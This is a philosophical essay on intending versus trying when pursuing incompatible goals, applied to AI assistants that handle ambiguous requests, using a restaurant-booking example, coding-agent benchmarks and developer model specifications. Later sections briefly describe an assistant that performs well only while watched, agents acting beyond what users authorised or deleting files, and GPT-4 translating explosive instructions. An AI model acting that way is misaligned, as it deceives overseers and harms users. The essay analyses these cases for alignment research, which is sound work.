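If the player doesn't intend to hit either target in particular, something else must guide his left hand's attempt at target 1 and his right hand's attempt at target 2. Bratman gave one account of this in 1984 and added to it in 1987. Richard Holton and Luca Ferrero have since described other states of mind that people might have when they pursue two plans that can't both succeed.

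A job search makes these accounts easier to compare, because it takes weeks and affects a person's other plans. Suppose Maya has applied to teach at a school in York and to run workshops at a museum in Cardiff. Both jobs start on 1 September, so she can take only one. She is preparing a sample lesson for the school and a written proposal for the museum, and she thinks she has a 30 per cent chance of an offer from each. Pursuing both jobs is sensible, but it isn't obvious what she intends.

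### Motivational potential

In 1984 Bratman left open what his player intends. The player might intend to try to hit each target, to hit each target if he can, or just to hit one of the two.

If "can" in "if he can" refers to the player's skill, he meets both conditions from the start, because Bratman says that he can hit each target, though not both. His two conditional intentions would then together require the impossible, so the condition has to be something like "if the other missile doesn't get there first". Two intentions of that kind are consistent, because Bratman doesn't count a conditional intention as unfulfilled when its condition turns out to be false.

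The player might instead intend to hit one of the two targets. The marksman who fires one gun at two close targets has an intention with the same content, yet Bratman thinks the player hits target 1 intentionally and the marksman doesn't. So what people do intentionally can't depend only on what they intend. Bratman therefore rejects an assumption he calls "tight fit", which the Simple View shares with the theory of volitions. On this assumption, if acting intentionally involves a special attitude at all, that attitude is in favour of the very thing the person does.

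Bratman replaces the tight fit between intention and intentional action with motivational potential, which he also applies to the jump shot. Given his desires and beliefs, the player could hit target 1 intentionally in carrying out his intention, so hitting it is in that intention's motivational potential.

Motivational potential explains nothing by itself, as Bratman admits when he calls it a "theoretical placeholder". Its definition already contains the word "intentionally", so it would be circular to say that the player hit target 1 intentionally because hitting it was in his intention's motivational potential. Even when hitting a target is in that potential, a particular hit may be unintentional. If a fault in the machine sent a stray missile into target 1, the player would have hit it by accident, although he could have hit it intentionally.

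A full theory would replace the placeholder with conditions that are sufficient for acting intentionally. Bratman sketches one set for cases like the video game. A person does A intentionally if:

1. she wants to do A, and for that reason intends to try to do it;
2. she does A in carrying out this intention;
3. she does A in the way she was trying to; and
4. her meeting conditions 2 and 3 depends, in an appropriate way, on her relevant skills.

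The player meets all four conditions when he hits target 1, and none of them requires him to intend to hit it. The conditions also exclude the cases they should. The marksman with one gun doesn't intend to try to hit target 1 in particular, so he fails the first condition. Betty, whose stray bullet released the hornets, fails the third, and Reggie, who won the lottery, fails the fourth.

Bratman's conditions are only sufficient, so they don't settle every case. The chess player who tries her hardest against a fragile friend doesn't want to win, so she doesn't meet the first condition. If she wins with a well-planned checkmate, she still seems to have won intentionally, and Bratman would need different conditions to explain why. He also doesn't say what makes a success depend on skill in an "appropriate" way, which is the problem of deviant causal chains.

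### Guiding desires and endeavouring

An intention to try, or to hit one target or the other, doesn't fully explain why the player's left hand follows target 1. In his 1987 book, Bratman explains this by a guiding desire. Many desires have little effect on what people do, but the player's desire to hit target 1 controls his left hand and, together with what he sees, corrects its movements. Bratman says that someone who pursues a goal in this way is *endeavouring* to achieve it. People who intend to do something normally endeavour to do it, but they can also endeavour to do things they don't intend.

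This separates the player's attitude to target 1 from the marathon runner's attitude to his sneakers. Bratman thinks both people do something intentionally without intending it, but only the player is endeavouring to do it. On this account Maya has a guiding desire for the York job, which makes her rehearse her lesson, and another for the Cardiff job, which makes her revise her proposal. Since desires don't have to be consistent, she can rationally have both.

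Kolodny objects that endeavouring does everything intending does. Someone who endeavours to hit a target has gone beyond wanting to hit it, looks for ways to do so, and keeps adjusting until he succeeds or gives up. If the only difference is that endeavours needn't be consistent, then "intention" may just be Bratman's word for an endeavour that he wants to hold to a stricter standard. The claim that intentions must be consistent would then be true by definition, and we couldn't use it to decide whether there is anything wrong with the player.

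One of Bratman's own arguments makes this objection more pressing. In 1984 he considered the proposal that an intention is a volition plus a disposition to keep it consistent with other volitions. He rejected this as arbitrary because it doesn't explain why people should treat only some of their volitions this way. Kolodny can ask the same question about endeavours.

Bratman's best reply is that people base other plans on their intentions in a way that they don't base them on their endeavours. Suppose Maya decides on York. She may still doubt that the school will appoint her, so she doesn't sign a lease, but she stops work on the museum's proposal and asks her friends about cheap areas of York. If she hears of a vacancy in Norwich, she either ignores it or reopens the question of where to work. If she were only endeavouring to get each job, she could apply to Norwich as well without changing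 her mind about anything. A friend could observe this difference in her behaviour before the school decides, and it explains why consistency matters more for intentions than for endeavours.

Kolodny could accept that these are two different states of mind and call both intentions. He already holds that people often form intentions to settle a question, and he can say that Maya does this in the first case but not in the second. The arcade case offers Bratman less support, because the player has no further task like looking for a flat, whichever target he hits. Bratman can still point to the player's willingness to add another target. If a third machine lit up and the player had a foot free, he could start playing that too, without feeling that he had abandoned his aim of hitting target 1.

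### Holton's partial intentions

In *Partial Belief, Partial Intention* (2008), Holton takes up the old question of whether intending to do something requires believing that one will succeed. He thinks philosophers have posed it badly by considering only full belief. People also have partial beliefs, and he argues that they have partial intentions too, which stand to full intentions much as partial beliefs stand to full ones. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), he holds that intending to do something requires at most a partial belief that one will do it.

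In Holton's main example, a borrower will lose his library privileges unless he returns or renews his overdue books today. He could drop them off after a seminar, but he knows he will probably be absorbed in ideas and cycle straight home. He could renew them online, but his password is on a scrap of paper at home, and he would need to take his laptop there. So he goes to the seminar with both the books and the laptop in his bag. Holton says that the borrower partially intends to return the books and partially intends to renew them.

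Holton calls an intention partial if the person also has at least one alternative intention that serves the same end. A partial intention needn't be half-hearted. Maya may be working as hard as she can on both applications, but each of her intentions is partial because the other also serves the end of having a job in September.

Partial intentions don't have to be consistent in the way full ones do. If I am 45 per cent confident that it will rain and 55 per cent confident that it won't, I can reasonably hold both partial beliefs, even though they can't both be true. Holton thinks we should allow the same for partial intentions, so the player can partially intend to hit each target.

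This also makes it easier to describe the player who keeps playing after the arcade owner links the two games. Holton can say that the player keeps both intentions, but that they have become partial because the games now offer two routes to a single reward.

Archer, in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, argues that Holton describes the library case without explaining it. A satisfactory account has to explain why the borrower can reasonably have both plans and why it would be a mistake to leave the books or the laptop behind. Two full intentions would explain why he should pack both, but they would be inconsistent. A disjunctive intention to return or renew the books would be consistent, but it doesn't explain the packing, since he can carry it out without taking the books anywhere. Holton defines an intention as partial when it has a rival that serves the same end. This definition identifies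 the borrower's situation but doesn't explain what about his state of mind makes the situation reasonable.

Archer compares this with the preface paradox, in which an author believes each statement in her book but doesn't believe that they are all true. Some philosophers explain her beliefs by saying they are partial. Defining a partial belief as the kind an author has in this situation would not explain her beliefs.

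The analogy with belief has another weakness. Someone can be fairly confident of getting a promotion this year without ever thinking about not getting it. She can lack full confidence without having a second belief, whereas Holton's partial intention requires a second intention. Archer also doubts that an attitude can be exempt from the demand for consistency and still require people to take the necessary means.

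Archer prefers Bratman's suggestion of an intention to try. The borrower intends to try to return the books and intends to try to renew them, and both attempts require him to pack something. This suggestion works only if an intention to try commits people to the necessary means, and Archer argues that it does. Suppose Emma has 500 dollars and is bidding for a vase. If she stops bidding when the price rises above 350, she has also stopped trying to buy the vase, because she is no longer doing what she thinks is necessary to buy it. Similarly, Maya would not be trying to get the York job if she didn't prepare the lesson the school requires.

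Holton had already objected that the borrower doesn't intend merely to *try* to return the books. The library isn't under siege, and if he gets home and finds the books still in his bag, he won't have tried to return them. Archer replies that forgetfulness is as real an obstacle as a siege, and that someone can intend to try and never try, just as someone can intend to kick a ball but have a stroke before kicking it.

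This reply is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with Archer's claim that packing the books is already part of trying to return them. If that claim is right, the forgetful borrower did try to return them. If packing is only preparation, he doesn't intend to make both attempts, since he will try to renew the books only if he forgets to return them. The account works better for Bratman's player, who makes his two attempts at the same time, and for Maya, who is already working on both applications.

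### Ferrero's temporary disjunctive intentions

Ferrero thinks a disjunctive intention of the right kind can explain why someone prepares for two incompatible results. He distinguishes two kinds. If someone offers you a tray with two cookies and you don't mind which you get, you can intend to take one or the other. You don't have to prepare for both, and you pick one when you reach the tray. But if you intend to go either to a conference in Italy or to a festival in Austria on the same dates, you may not yet know which would be better but expect to find out. In the meantime you have to keep both trips possible, even if that means paying two deposits.

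Ferrero calls this second kind a "pro-tempore" disjunctive intention, meaning one that is disjunctive only for the time being. It covers two stages. At first the person pursues both projects. Once she has decided which is better, she continues with that one alone. If she still hasn't decided when she can no longer pursue both, she picks one as she would pick a cookie. Throughout, she believes that the two projects will eventually exclude each other.

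Such an intention is consistent because it doesn't require her to complete both projects. It also avoids Archer's objection to ordinary disjunctive intentions. Maya could get one job or the other without preparing the lesson for York, but she needs to prepare it to keep York open as an option, which is part of what she intends.

Ferrero argues that a person with such an intention has still settled something, because when Maya eventually drops one of the jobs, she will be carrying out her intention, not giving it up. Until then, her plan is also useful to other people. It may even make her more predictable than a plan to go to York would, because she will avoid any way of pursuing York that rules out Cardiff.

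Holton anticipated a rival account of this kind. Ferrero discusses an example from Holton's 2009 book in which a storm has brought down a tree. The owner might lever it away with a crowbar, cut it up with a chainsaw, drag it with a rope, or pay a tree company to move it. Holton argues that if the owner phones the company, the call is explained by his partial intention to get the company to move the tree, not by a disjunctive intention to do one of the four.

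Ferrero answers that an intention to keep the company available, together with the belief that this requires a phone call, explains the call just as well. He adds that Holton's explanation doesn't account for the call's timing. The owner may phone this morning because he will spend the afternoon borrowing a saw. A partial intention about the company doesn't concern the saw, so it can't explain why he phones in the morning, whereas a single intention that covers all the options can. The same is true of Maya if she finishes her lesson on Monday because her proposal to the museum is due on Friday.

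Ferrero's account fits Maya better than the video-game player. She may learn something that makes one job preferable, such as what the school is like to work in. The player doesn't mind which target he hits and won't learn anything that changes this. He pursues both because he doesn't know which he will *manage* to hit. His intention is indifferent between the options, like the one about the cookies, but it requires him to work on both, like the one about the trips. Ferrero could allow for this mixture by letting the first stage end either when the agent judges one option better or when he succeeds at one.

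### A third offer

A library offers Maya a job before York and Cardiff have decided. The job also starts on 1 September, and she has to answer by Friday. Bratman, Holton and Ferrero don't discuss such a case, but their accounts have different implications for it.

| Account | What Maya can plan around now | How the library's offer bears on her plans |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions to try (Bratman, 1984) | Interviews and deadlines | It conflicts with them only until she has finished trying |
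| Guiding desires (Bratman, 1987) | Little, unless she also has a wider intention | It competes with her other desires |
| Partial intentions (Holton) | Having two routes to a job | It is a third route to the same end |
| A temporary disjunctive intention (Ferrero) | Keeping York and Cardiff open, then choosing | Accepting it means abandoning her plan |

If Maya intends only to try for each job, she has carried out her intentions once she has given her lesson and sent her proposal. Accepting the library job after that wouldn't conflict with those intentions. This seems wrong if she has already told her family that she is going to York or Cardiff. Bratman can reply that she also intends to take one of the two jobs.

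With only guiding desires, she would have to compare her prospects. If her chances at York and Cardiff are independent, she has a 51 per cent chance of at least one offer, calculated as for the player's two shots. Suppose those two jobs are equally attractive and having no job is worth nothing to her. Then she should accept the library job if it is worth more than 51 per cent as much to her as either of them.

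Holton says that partial intentions curtail deliberation by limiting people to a few plans, so on his account she has a reason not to keep looking at new vacancies. But if all she wanted was a job in September, the library job guarantees that, and she no longer needs the other two plans. Ferrero's account applies best if she has already decided that it will be either York or Cardiff. Accepting the library job would then be a change of mind. A good enough offer might justify it, but her existing plan doesn't provide for it.

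The accounts also differ about what Maya does intentionally, though the example needs a small change to show this. As it stands, she could have intended to win both offers, since she might have received both. If she accepts an offer from York, she then has an ordinary intention to take that job. Both intentions are compatible with the Simple View. Suppose instead that one charity runs both the school and the museum and never makes a candidate more than one offer. Maya knows this, applies for both jobs anyway, and wins the York offer by teaching an excellent lesson.

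She now meets Bratman's four conditions, so on his view she wins the York offer intentionally without having intended to win it. Adding guiding desires doesn't change this. On Holton's account, she did partially intend to win it. A defender of the Simple View could therefore claim instead that acting intentionally requires either a full or a partial intention. This thesis is weaker than the one Bratman attacked, and it depends on whether Holton can answer Archer.

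Ferrero is writing about planning, not what makes an action intentional, but he says that Maya can have a full intention about York "as one of the alternative options". Whether this helps the Simple View depends on what counts as carrying out that intention. If she must win the York offer to carry it out, then she has a matching intention about Cardiff and knows that the two can't both succeed. If she only needs to pursue York while it remains open, she can carry out both intentions, but neither is an intention to win the offer that she wins.

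## An AI assistant that acts on several readings of one request

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, defines an AI system as aligned with its operator if it is *trying* to do what the operator wants it to do. This definition separates an assistant's motives from its knowledge and ability, so an aligned assistant can still misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. Learning more would make it better at its job without making it more aligned. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called the same property "intent alignment" but still defined it by what the system is trying to do. If Bratman is right that someone can try to do something without intending to do it, the name and the definition may not apply to the same systems.

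Whether an assistant meets the definition also depends on how we describe what it is trying to do. Suppose it goes to buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts this assistant as aligned because it is trying to do *what the operator wants*, even though it isn't trying to buy oranges. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading of the definition. On the *de re* reading, which he rejects, the assistant would have to be trying to do the particular thing the operator wants, in this case buying oranges.

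He concedes that it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system, and that "what H wants", where H is the operator, is even more problematic. Even if we assume that an assistant can try and intend, it can still be unclear what the operator wants, because a request can often mean more than one thing.

### One request and five responses

On a Wednesday, Ruth asks her assistant to book a table for four at her usual restaurant "next Friday". She might mean the Friday two days away or the one after that. From her past messages, the assistant estimates a 60 per cent chance that she means the later Friday and a 30 per cent chance that she means the nearer one. The other 10 per cent covers slips, such as writing "Friday" when she meant Thursday. The two main readings are incompatible because she wants only one dinner.

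The assistant can guess and book the later Friday, or it can ask her. It can fill in a booking form for each date, label the forms, and leave her to submit the right one. It can book both tables and cancel one when it learns which she meant. Or it can book the Wednesday in between. The last two options are ways of hedging.

| Response | What the assistant tries to do | What it intends | What it does intentionally if this works | Closest philosophical case |
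|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | Give Ruth the table she meant | To book the later Friday | Books the later Friday and gives her what she meant | One shot at a hidden target |
| Ask | Find out which Friday she means | To find out now and book afterwards | Finds out, then books the right Friday | Reading the label before shooting |
| Offer labelled alternatives | Make either booking easy for her | To fill in both forms | Fills in both forms; Ruth makes the booking | None, since Ruth takes the shot |
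| Book both and keep one | Give her what she meant, with each booking | To make both bookings and cancel the spare | Makes both bookings and gives her what she meant | A shot through each screen at a hidden target |
| Blend | Get close to both dates | To book the Wednesday | Books the Wednesday | One gun aimed between two targets |

If the assistant guesses correctly, we can again ask whether it was just lucky. If it had tossed a coin, it would have booked the later Friday intentionally but given Ruth what she meant only by chance. But it relied on her past messages, and its success depends partly on its skill at interpreting them. So it seems that the assistant intentionally gave her what she meant, even though it had serious doubts. If the guess is wrong, the assistant still booked the later Friday intentionally, but it did not intentionally book the wrong night, just as Hamlet did not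 intentionally kill Polonius.

When the assistant asks, it isn't yet trying to book a table, just as someone buying paint isn't yet trying to paint her house. But it may already be trying to do what Ruth wants. Christiano says that an aligned AI would also try to clarify its operator's preferences in the way the operator wants. It should therefore weigh how much the decision matters, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. It can get this wrong too and still be aligned, for instance by misjudging when it may interrupt.

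Booking both tables is closer to the game in which the player fires through two screens at a single hidden target than to Bratman's linked games. The linked machines make it impossible to hit both targets, but the assistant can get both tables, so it can consistently intend to make both bookings. Only one of them can be *the table Ruth meant*, just as the target is behind only one of the screens. The assistant also has both kinds of doubt, since it doesn't know which reading is correct and may get some detail of the booking wrong.

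This hedge is therefore not a counterexample to the Simple View. If Ruth meant the later Friday, the assistant booked that table intentionally and intended to book it. Its intention to give her whichever table she meant explains both bookings, so we don't need to attribute two conflicting intentions to it, one to give her what she meant by booking the later Friday and another to do so by booking the nearer one. This single intention resembles Ferrero's temporary disjunctive intentions, because it requires the assistant to keep both options open for now and drop one later.

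Bratman's problem returns if the restaurant allows each customer only one booking and its website rejects both requests when they arrive at the same moment. Suppose the website is also unreliable, so the assistant submits a request for each Friday to raise the chance that one gets through. It is trying to get each table while knowing that it can't get both, just as Bratman's player tries to hit each of two targets while knowing that he can't hit both. If the request for the later Friday succeeds, the assistant seems to have booked that table intentionally, but whether it intended to book it is as disputed as in the video-game case.

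The game with a hidden label better fits a case in which the assistant forwards Ruth's message to the restaurant's owner, who has known her for years and understands what she means by "next Friday". The assistant intentionally gets her the table she meant without ever learning the date. The shooter whose target has its label on the back likewise hits the target in front of him without intentionally hitting target 1. In both cases, the agent aims at something under one description and doesn't know which more specific description applies. An assistant that makes the booking itself must know which date it is booking, because it has to enter the date on the booking form.

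### Whether a compromise counts as trying

The Wednesday booking satisfies neither reading. The assistant could take a reading into account without trying to satisfy it, so the fact that it considered both doesn't show that it was trying to do what Ruth wanted.

Aiming one gun between two targets can be a sensible attempt to hit one of them if they are close together and the shot might stray either way. If the targets are ten metres apart, it is an attempt to hit neither. Whether it makes sense to blend two readings of a request likewise depends on how close they are. If Ruth had asked for a table "around seven or eight", half past seven would probably suit her whichever she preferred. But if "Friday" could mean either of two Fridays, no day between them would fit either reading.

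Ludwig's condition that an attempt must be *designed* to bring about its result explains the difference. An assistant that knows Ruth wants a Friday can't think of a Wednesday booking as designed to give her one. Perhaps it is trying to limit how wrong it will be. Suppose its developers had trained it to minimise the square of its error in days. If we ignore the 10 per cent chance of a slip, the odds are two to one in favour of the Friday nine days away over the Friday two days away. Booking the later Friday gives an average penalty of (1/3) × 7², or about 16. Booking the Wednesday, seven days away, gives (2/3) × 2² + (1/3) × 5², which is 11. The Wednesday therefore scores better, even though it is certain to be useless.

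An assistant that books the Wednesday for this reason is not trying to do what Ruth wants, even *de dicto*. But if it wrongly believes that she would be happy with any evening near the dates she might have meant, then it is trying to do what she wants and has merely misunderstood her. So to tell whether the assistant is aligned in Christiano's sense, we need to know both what it booked and what it believed the booking would achieve.

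### When it is worth acting on both readings

Kolodny's inequality can be used to work out when the assistant should act on both readings. Suppose the assistant gets details such as the time and the number of people right nine times out of ten, and that a booking with the wrong details is useless to Ruth. If it books only the later Friday, its chance of success is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. If it books both Fridays, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Putting these into the inequality gives (1 − 0.81 + 0.54) / (0.81 − 0.54), or 0.73 / 0.27. To justify booking both, the benefit of the right table must therefore be at least about 2.7 times the harm of a useless booking.

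Adding the nearer Friday to the plan has a 27 per cent chance of turning failure into success and a 73 per cent chance of producing one more useless booking. The extra booking is worthwhile if 0.27 times the gain from success is at least 0.73 times the loss from a useless booking.

Bratman replies to Kolodny that the player can try for each target without intending to hit it. That reply doesn't help Ruth's assistant. If the restaurant keeps a deposit, Ruth loses the money whatever the assistant's state of mind was. The assistant can use the calculation to decide what to do without knowing whether trying involves intending.

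The inequality compares acting on one reading with acting on both, but it leaves out the option of asking Ruth which date she meant. Suppose the right table is worth £30 to her, her answer would settle the date, and the table will still be free when she replies. The assistant then succeeds nine times in ten.

| Response | Average gain if a useless booking costs £1 | Average gain if it costs £20 |
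|---|---|---|
| Guess the later Friday | £15.74 | £7.00 |
| Book both | £23.11 | £0.50 |
| Ask first | £26.90, less the cost of asking | £25.00, less the cost of asking |

When cancelling is nearly free, asking leaves Ruth less than £4 better off than booking both. If she is in a meeting and the restaurant is filling up, the assistant should book both tables and ask later. If each table requires a £20 deposit, booking both is the worst choice, and asking is worthwhile unless she would pay more than £18 to avoid the time and irritation.

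Irreversible actions can make failure worse, but they can also make success impossible. Suppose Ruth already has tables on both Fridays and writes, "Cancel next Friday." The restaurant has a waiting list, so she can't get a cancelled table back. If the assistant cancels both, it will certainly cancel one she wanted to keep. It then has no chance of doing what she meant, so no reward for success, however large, could justify cancelling both. It is as if the linked machines shut down whenever the player fired at both targets. The assistant can still prepare two labelled cancellation forms, since neither has any effect until she submits it.

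### How coding agents handle unclear requests

Coding agents, which write and run software for their users, face versions of this problem with more serious consequences. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) introduces a test with 69 families of tasks based on real incidents in DevOps, the work of deploying and running software. The test varies how clear the user's aim is, how clearly the instruction identifies its target, and how much damage a mistake could do (the "blast radius"). The environment and the correct safe action stay the same, so any change in the agent's behaviour comes from the instruction.

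The scoring separates safe successes from actions on the wrong target and actions that exceed what the user authorised. When an agent does nothing, it also distinguishes asking for clarification from refusing, putting the task off and returning an empty answer. This is more informative than a single success rate because guessing and hedging fail in different ways. If a user says "restart the server" and there are two, an agent that guesses may restart the wrong one, while an agent that restarts both will restart the right one but has presumably done more than the user authorised.

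The test covered five agent configurations, using the coding tools OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex. Unclear targets were the main source of actions on the wrong target, as we would expect of agents that guess. The weak effect of cues about the blast radius is more worrying. In Ruth's case, raising the cost of a mistake from £1 to £20 turned booking both from a good option into the worst one. An agent that behaves in nearly the same way whatever the possible damage is failing to take the size of that damage into account. It may not notice the cues or may give them too little weight, and we can't tell which from its actions alone.

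Other tests measure how well agents ask clarifying questions. *ClarEval* (2026) starts from clear programming problems and has a language model make them ambiguous or incomplete, for example by keeping the goal and removing the specific logic. But it instructs the agent to ask whenever a task is ambiguous or lacks critical details, so a good score shows that the agent can recognise a gap and ask about it when told to. Ruth needs an assistant that also asks without being told, and refrains when the question isn't worth her time.

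*SWE-Clar* (2026) comes closer to this. A coding agent receives an incomplete request for a new piece of software and can ask a simulated client as many questions as it chooses before it starts building. Acceptance tests then score the software. The agent also answers questions about what the client required, without being able to ask the client anything more. An agent could write good code for the wrong requirements, or understand the client perfectly and write bad code. These two failures correspond to the two kinds of doubt in Ruth's case, about the reading and about carrying it out.

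Neither score measures whether the agent was trying to do what the client wanted. Christiano's aligned assistant could do badly on both if it lacked the knowledge or the skill. The title of *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) fits his *de dicto* reading, but the paper is about measuring whether agents' outcomes are aligned. An agent can produce the outcome a person wants by luck or for the wrong reasons, so good outcomes are only indirect evidence of what it was trying to do.

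### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To prevent such mistakes, the assistant should identify which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user intends, and ask "as appropriate". This is good advice for Ruth's cancellation, which depends entirely on such an assumption.

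OpenAI listed the desktop case under "misaligned goals", separately from errors in carrying out a task. But an assistant that deletes the files because it thinks the user wants an empty desktop is aligned by Christiano's definition, since it is trying to do what the user wants. OpenAI's classification makes sense for a developer, because the user has lost the files either way, while Christiano's makes sense for someone looking for a remedy. An assistant that misunderstands what people want needs better information, and one that doesn't care needs different motives.

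OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) made faithfulness to human intent one of five core values. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the new version with the old. By Mowshowitz's account, models should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, and if it is ambiguous, they should cover all of its readings where possible. They should also seek clarification as needed or offer safer alternatives.

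Acting on every reading suits Ruth's booking when cancelling is free. It would be a poor rule for bookings with large deposits, and it isn't possible for her cancellation, because acting on either reading rules out the other. The qualification "where possible" therefore matters, since a model that took it to mean "where nothing prevents me from doing both" would cancel both tables.

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new Spec, OpenAI warns the model not to act on a user's expected choice before the user makes it. OpenAI wrote this about people who might change their minds on reflection, such as someone about to send an angry email, but the same caution applies to guessing what a request meant. The assistant has good evidence that Ruth means the later Friday, but she hasn't said so, and it should remember that before doing anything it can't undo.

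According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new Spec also has a subsection on how context, including conversations and memories, should inform a model's understanding of what people intend. Better use of context could remove much of the need to hedge. If the assistant remembered that Ruth almost always says "this Friday" for the nearer one, it might put that reading at 90 per cent and the other at 5. A second booking would then add only 4.5 percentage points to its chance of success, and would be worthwhile only if the right table were worth at least about 21 times what a useless booking costs.

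Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies less on rules of action. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles. With either approach, a model still has to judge whether a particular question is worth asking. Even if a rule names the considerations or good character makes the model care about them, in Ruth's case it also needs a fair estimate of the odds and the downsides.

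### If alignment meant intending

Whether we define alignment by trying or by intending makes little difference for Ruth's assistant. The assistant intends to give her the table she meant, which is a single, consistent intention however many bookings it makes. The two definitions give different results when the assistant expects to fail or doesn't care about succeeding.

Suppose Ruth, a mathematician, asks the assistant to prove a conjecture, and it works on the problem for days though it thinks it has only a 5 per cent chance of success. On Mele's view, nobody intends to do what they think they probably won't do, so the assistant doesn't intend to prove the conjecture. If alignment required intending, the assistant would not count as aligned on this task, however hard it worked. That seems wrong, and it conflicts with Christiano's aim of keeping alignment separate from ability. Unless we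 reject Mele's condition, defining alignment by trying gives a better result here.

Defining alignment by what an assistant intends, rather than what it tries to do, works better for a reluctant assistant. Like the chess player with the fragile friend, such an assistant does its best on every request only because its developers would notice if it didn't, and it hopes each time to fail. It is trying to do what its operator wants, so it is aligned under the wording of Christiano's definition. But he says that alignment is about an assistant's motives, and this assistant's motives are bad. He could reply that it isn't trying to do what its operator wants *in general*, since it would stop as soon as nobody was watching. He would then be relying on what the assistant is disposed to do later, which brings his definition closer to what Bratman calls intending.

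Intentions also matter after the attempt is over. An assistant that has booked both tables has already tried to give Ruth the one she meant. If it were committed only to trying, it would have no reason to remember the spare table on Thursday night. If it also intended to leave her with just the dinner she wanted, it would cancel the spare in time and avoid promising her evening to someone else before then. We could ask for both trying and intending, but if intending requires expecting to succeed, this would again exclude the honest attempt at the conjecture.

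### Two formal definitions and the two targets

Christiano expected his imprecise definition to match some more precise concept. Computer scientists have proposed precise definitions of intention for AI systems, and Bratman's linked games are a good test of these definitions.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had its action made no difference to that outcome. This test fails in a case with two victims. Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella to die, and either death would be reason enough. If he couldn't affect whether Rufus dies, he would still plant it to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so the test implies that he intends neither death. They solve this by looking for the smallest set of outcomes such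 that, if those outcomes were fixed as the action would make them, some alternative action would be at least as good for the agent. The agent intends to affect every outcome in that set.

We can apply this to the linked games, where a player whose missiles each have a 30 per cent chance of being on course has a 42 per cent chance of the reward if he plays both games. If he walked away but target 1 still fared as it would have if he had played, his chance would be 21 per cent, so he would rather play. The same is true of target 2. If both targets fared as they would have if he had played, he could walk away and keep his 42 per cent chance. The smallest set that makes walking away as good as playing therefore contains both targets, so he intends to affect each.

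Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner determine which results the player intends by picking, for each outcome, the best value he considers possible. For each target, that value is a hit. The player therefore intends to hit target 1 and intends to hit target 2, but he doesn't intend to hit both together, because he knows he can't. McCann and Adams would agree with all of this.

The result does not support them, because the definition does not require intentions to fit into one plan and so could not have given Bratman's answer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the smallest set as the outcomes that the agent is "trying to affect", which Bratman could accept as an account of trying. They also grant that people often prefer "hopes" to "intends" when success is a matter of chance, and give the example of a doctor whose operation has a 30 per cent chance of curing a patient.

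The result also depends on which alternatives we compare. If we compare playing both games only with playing the left one, the definition implies that the player intends to hit target 2 but not target 1, because target 2 is what the second game adds. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this dependence. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that will impress his girlfriend and pays as well as the one everyone expected him to take. Compared with the expected job, he intends only to impress her. Peet's contrastive intentions depend on alternatives in a similar way.

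Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition lets an agent intend outcomes it can't influence. For example, an algorithm that recommends videos might earn the most when the user falls asleep with the app running. Because that is the best outcome for the algorithm, the definition implies that it intends the user to fall asleep, even though none of its recommendations can cause this.

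They therefore tie intentions to *settings*, the possible states of everything outside the agent's control. In one of their examples, a spy signals to submarines to send them into minefields. The spy intentionally causes the submarines to go east in settings where the mines are to the east, and west in settings where the mines are to the west. An outcome in a setting counts as intended only if it belongs to a smallest collection of outcomes and settings that gives the agent its reason for acting.

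The linked games have four settings. Only the first missile is on course in 21 per cent of cases, only the second in another 21 per cent, both in 9 per cent, and neither in 49 per cent. The player's reason for playing instead of walking away consists of the hit on target 1 in the first setting and the hit on target 2 in the second. So if he hits target 1, he intentionally caused that hit, but he did not intentionally cause anything about target 2, because the setting he was in includes no hit on it. He does not have two incompatible intentions in any setting, so the puzzle seems to disappear.

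But this implies that the player intended only the hit he achieved, which Bratman ruled out by symmetry. The spy's signal depends on where the mines are, whereas the player doesn't know which setting he is in and does exactly the same thing with both hands in either. If he misses both targets, the definition correctly implies that he caused no hit intentionally, but it doesn't cover the two results he was trying to bring about. Ward and colleagues say that they are defining the intention *with which* an agent acts, and that this differs from both intentional action and intentions for the future. But someone who fires at a target and misses still fired with the intention of hitting something, and we need to describe that intention too.

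The behavioural version of Ward and colleagues' definition of intention is more useful for assistants, because it doesn't require us to know an agent's beliefs or goals. In this version, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome in advance changes what the agent does. When a user told OpenAI's GPT-4 that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, it told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it answered his question about aspirin. They conclude that GPT-4 had intended to get him an ambulance.

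We could tell Ruth's assistant that she already has a table for the later Friday and see whether it still books one. But this would also be evidence that she meant the nearer Friday, so the assistant might act differently because it had reinterpreted her request. Ward and colleagues met a similar difficulty. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. More probably, the extra sentence drew its attention to what the text was about. A cleaner test would be to tell the assistant that the restaurant keeps a table for Ruth *every* Friday, which guarantees her dinner without revealing which Friday she had in mind.

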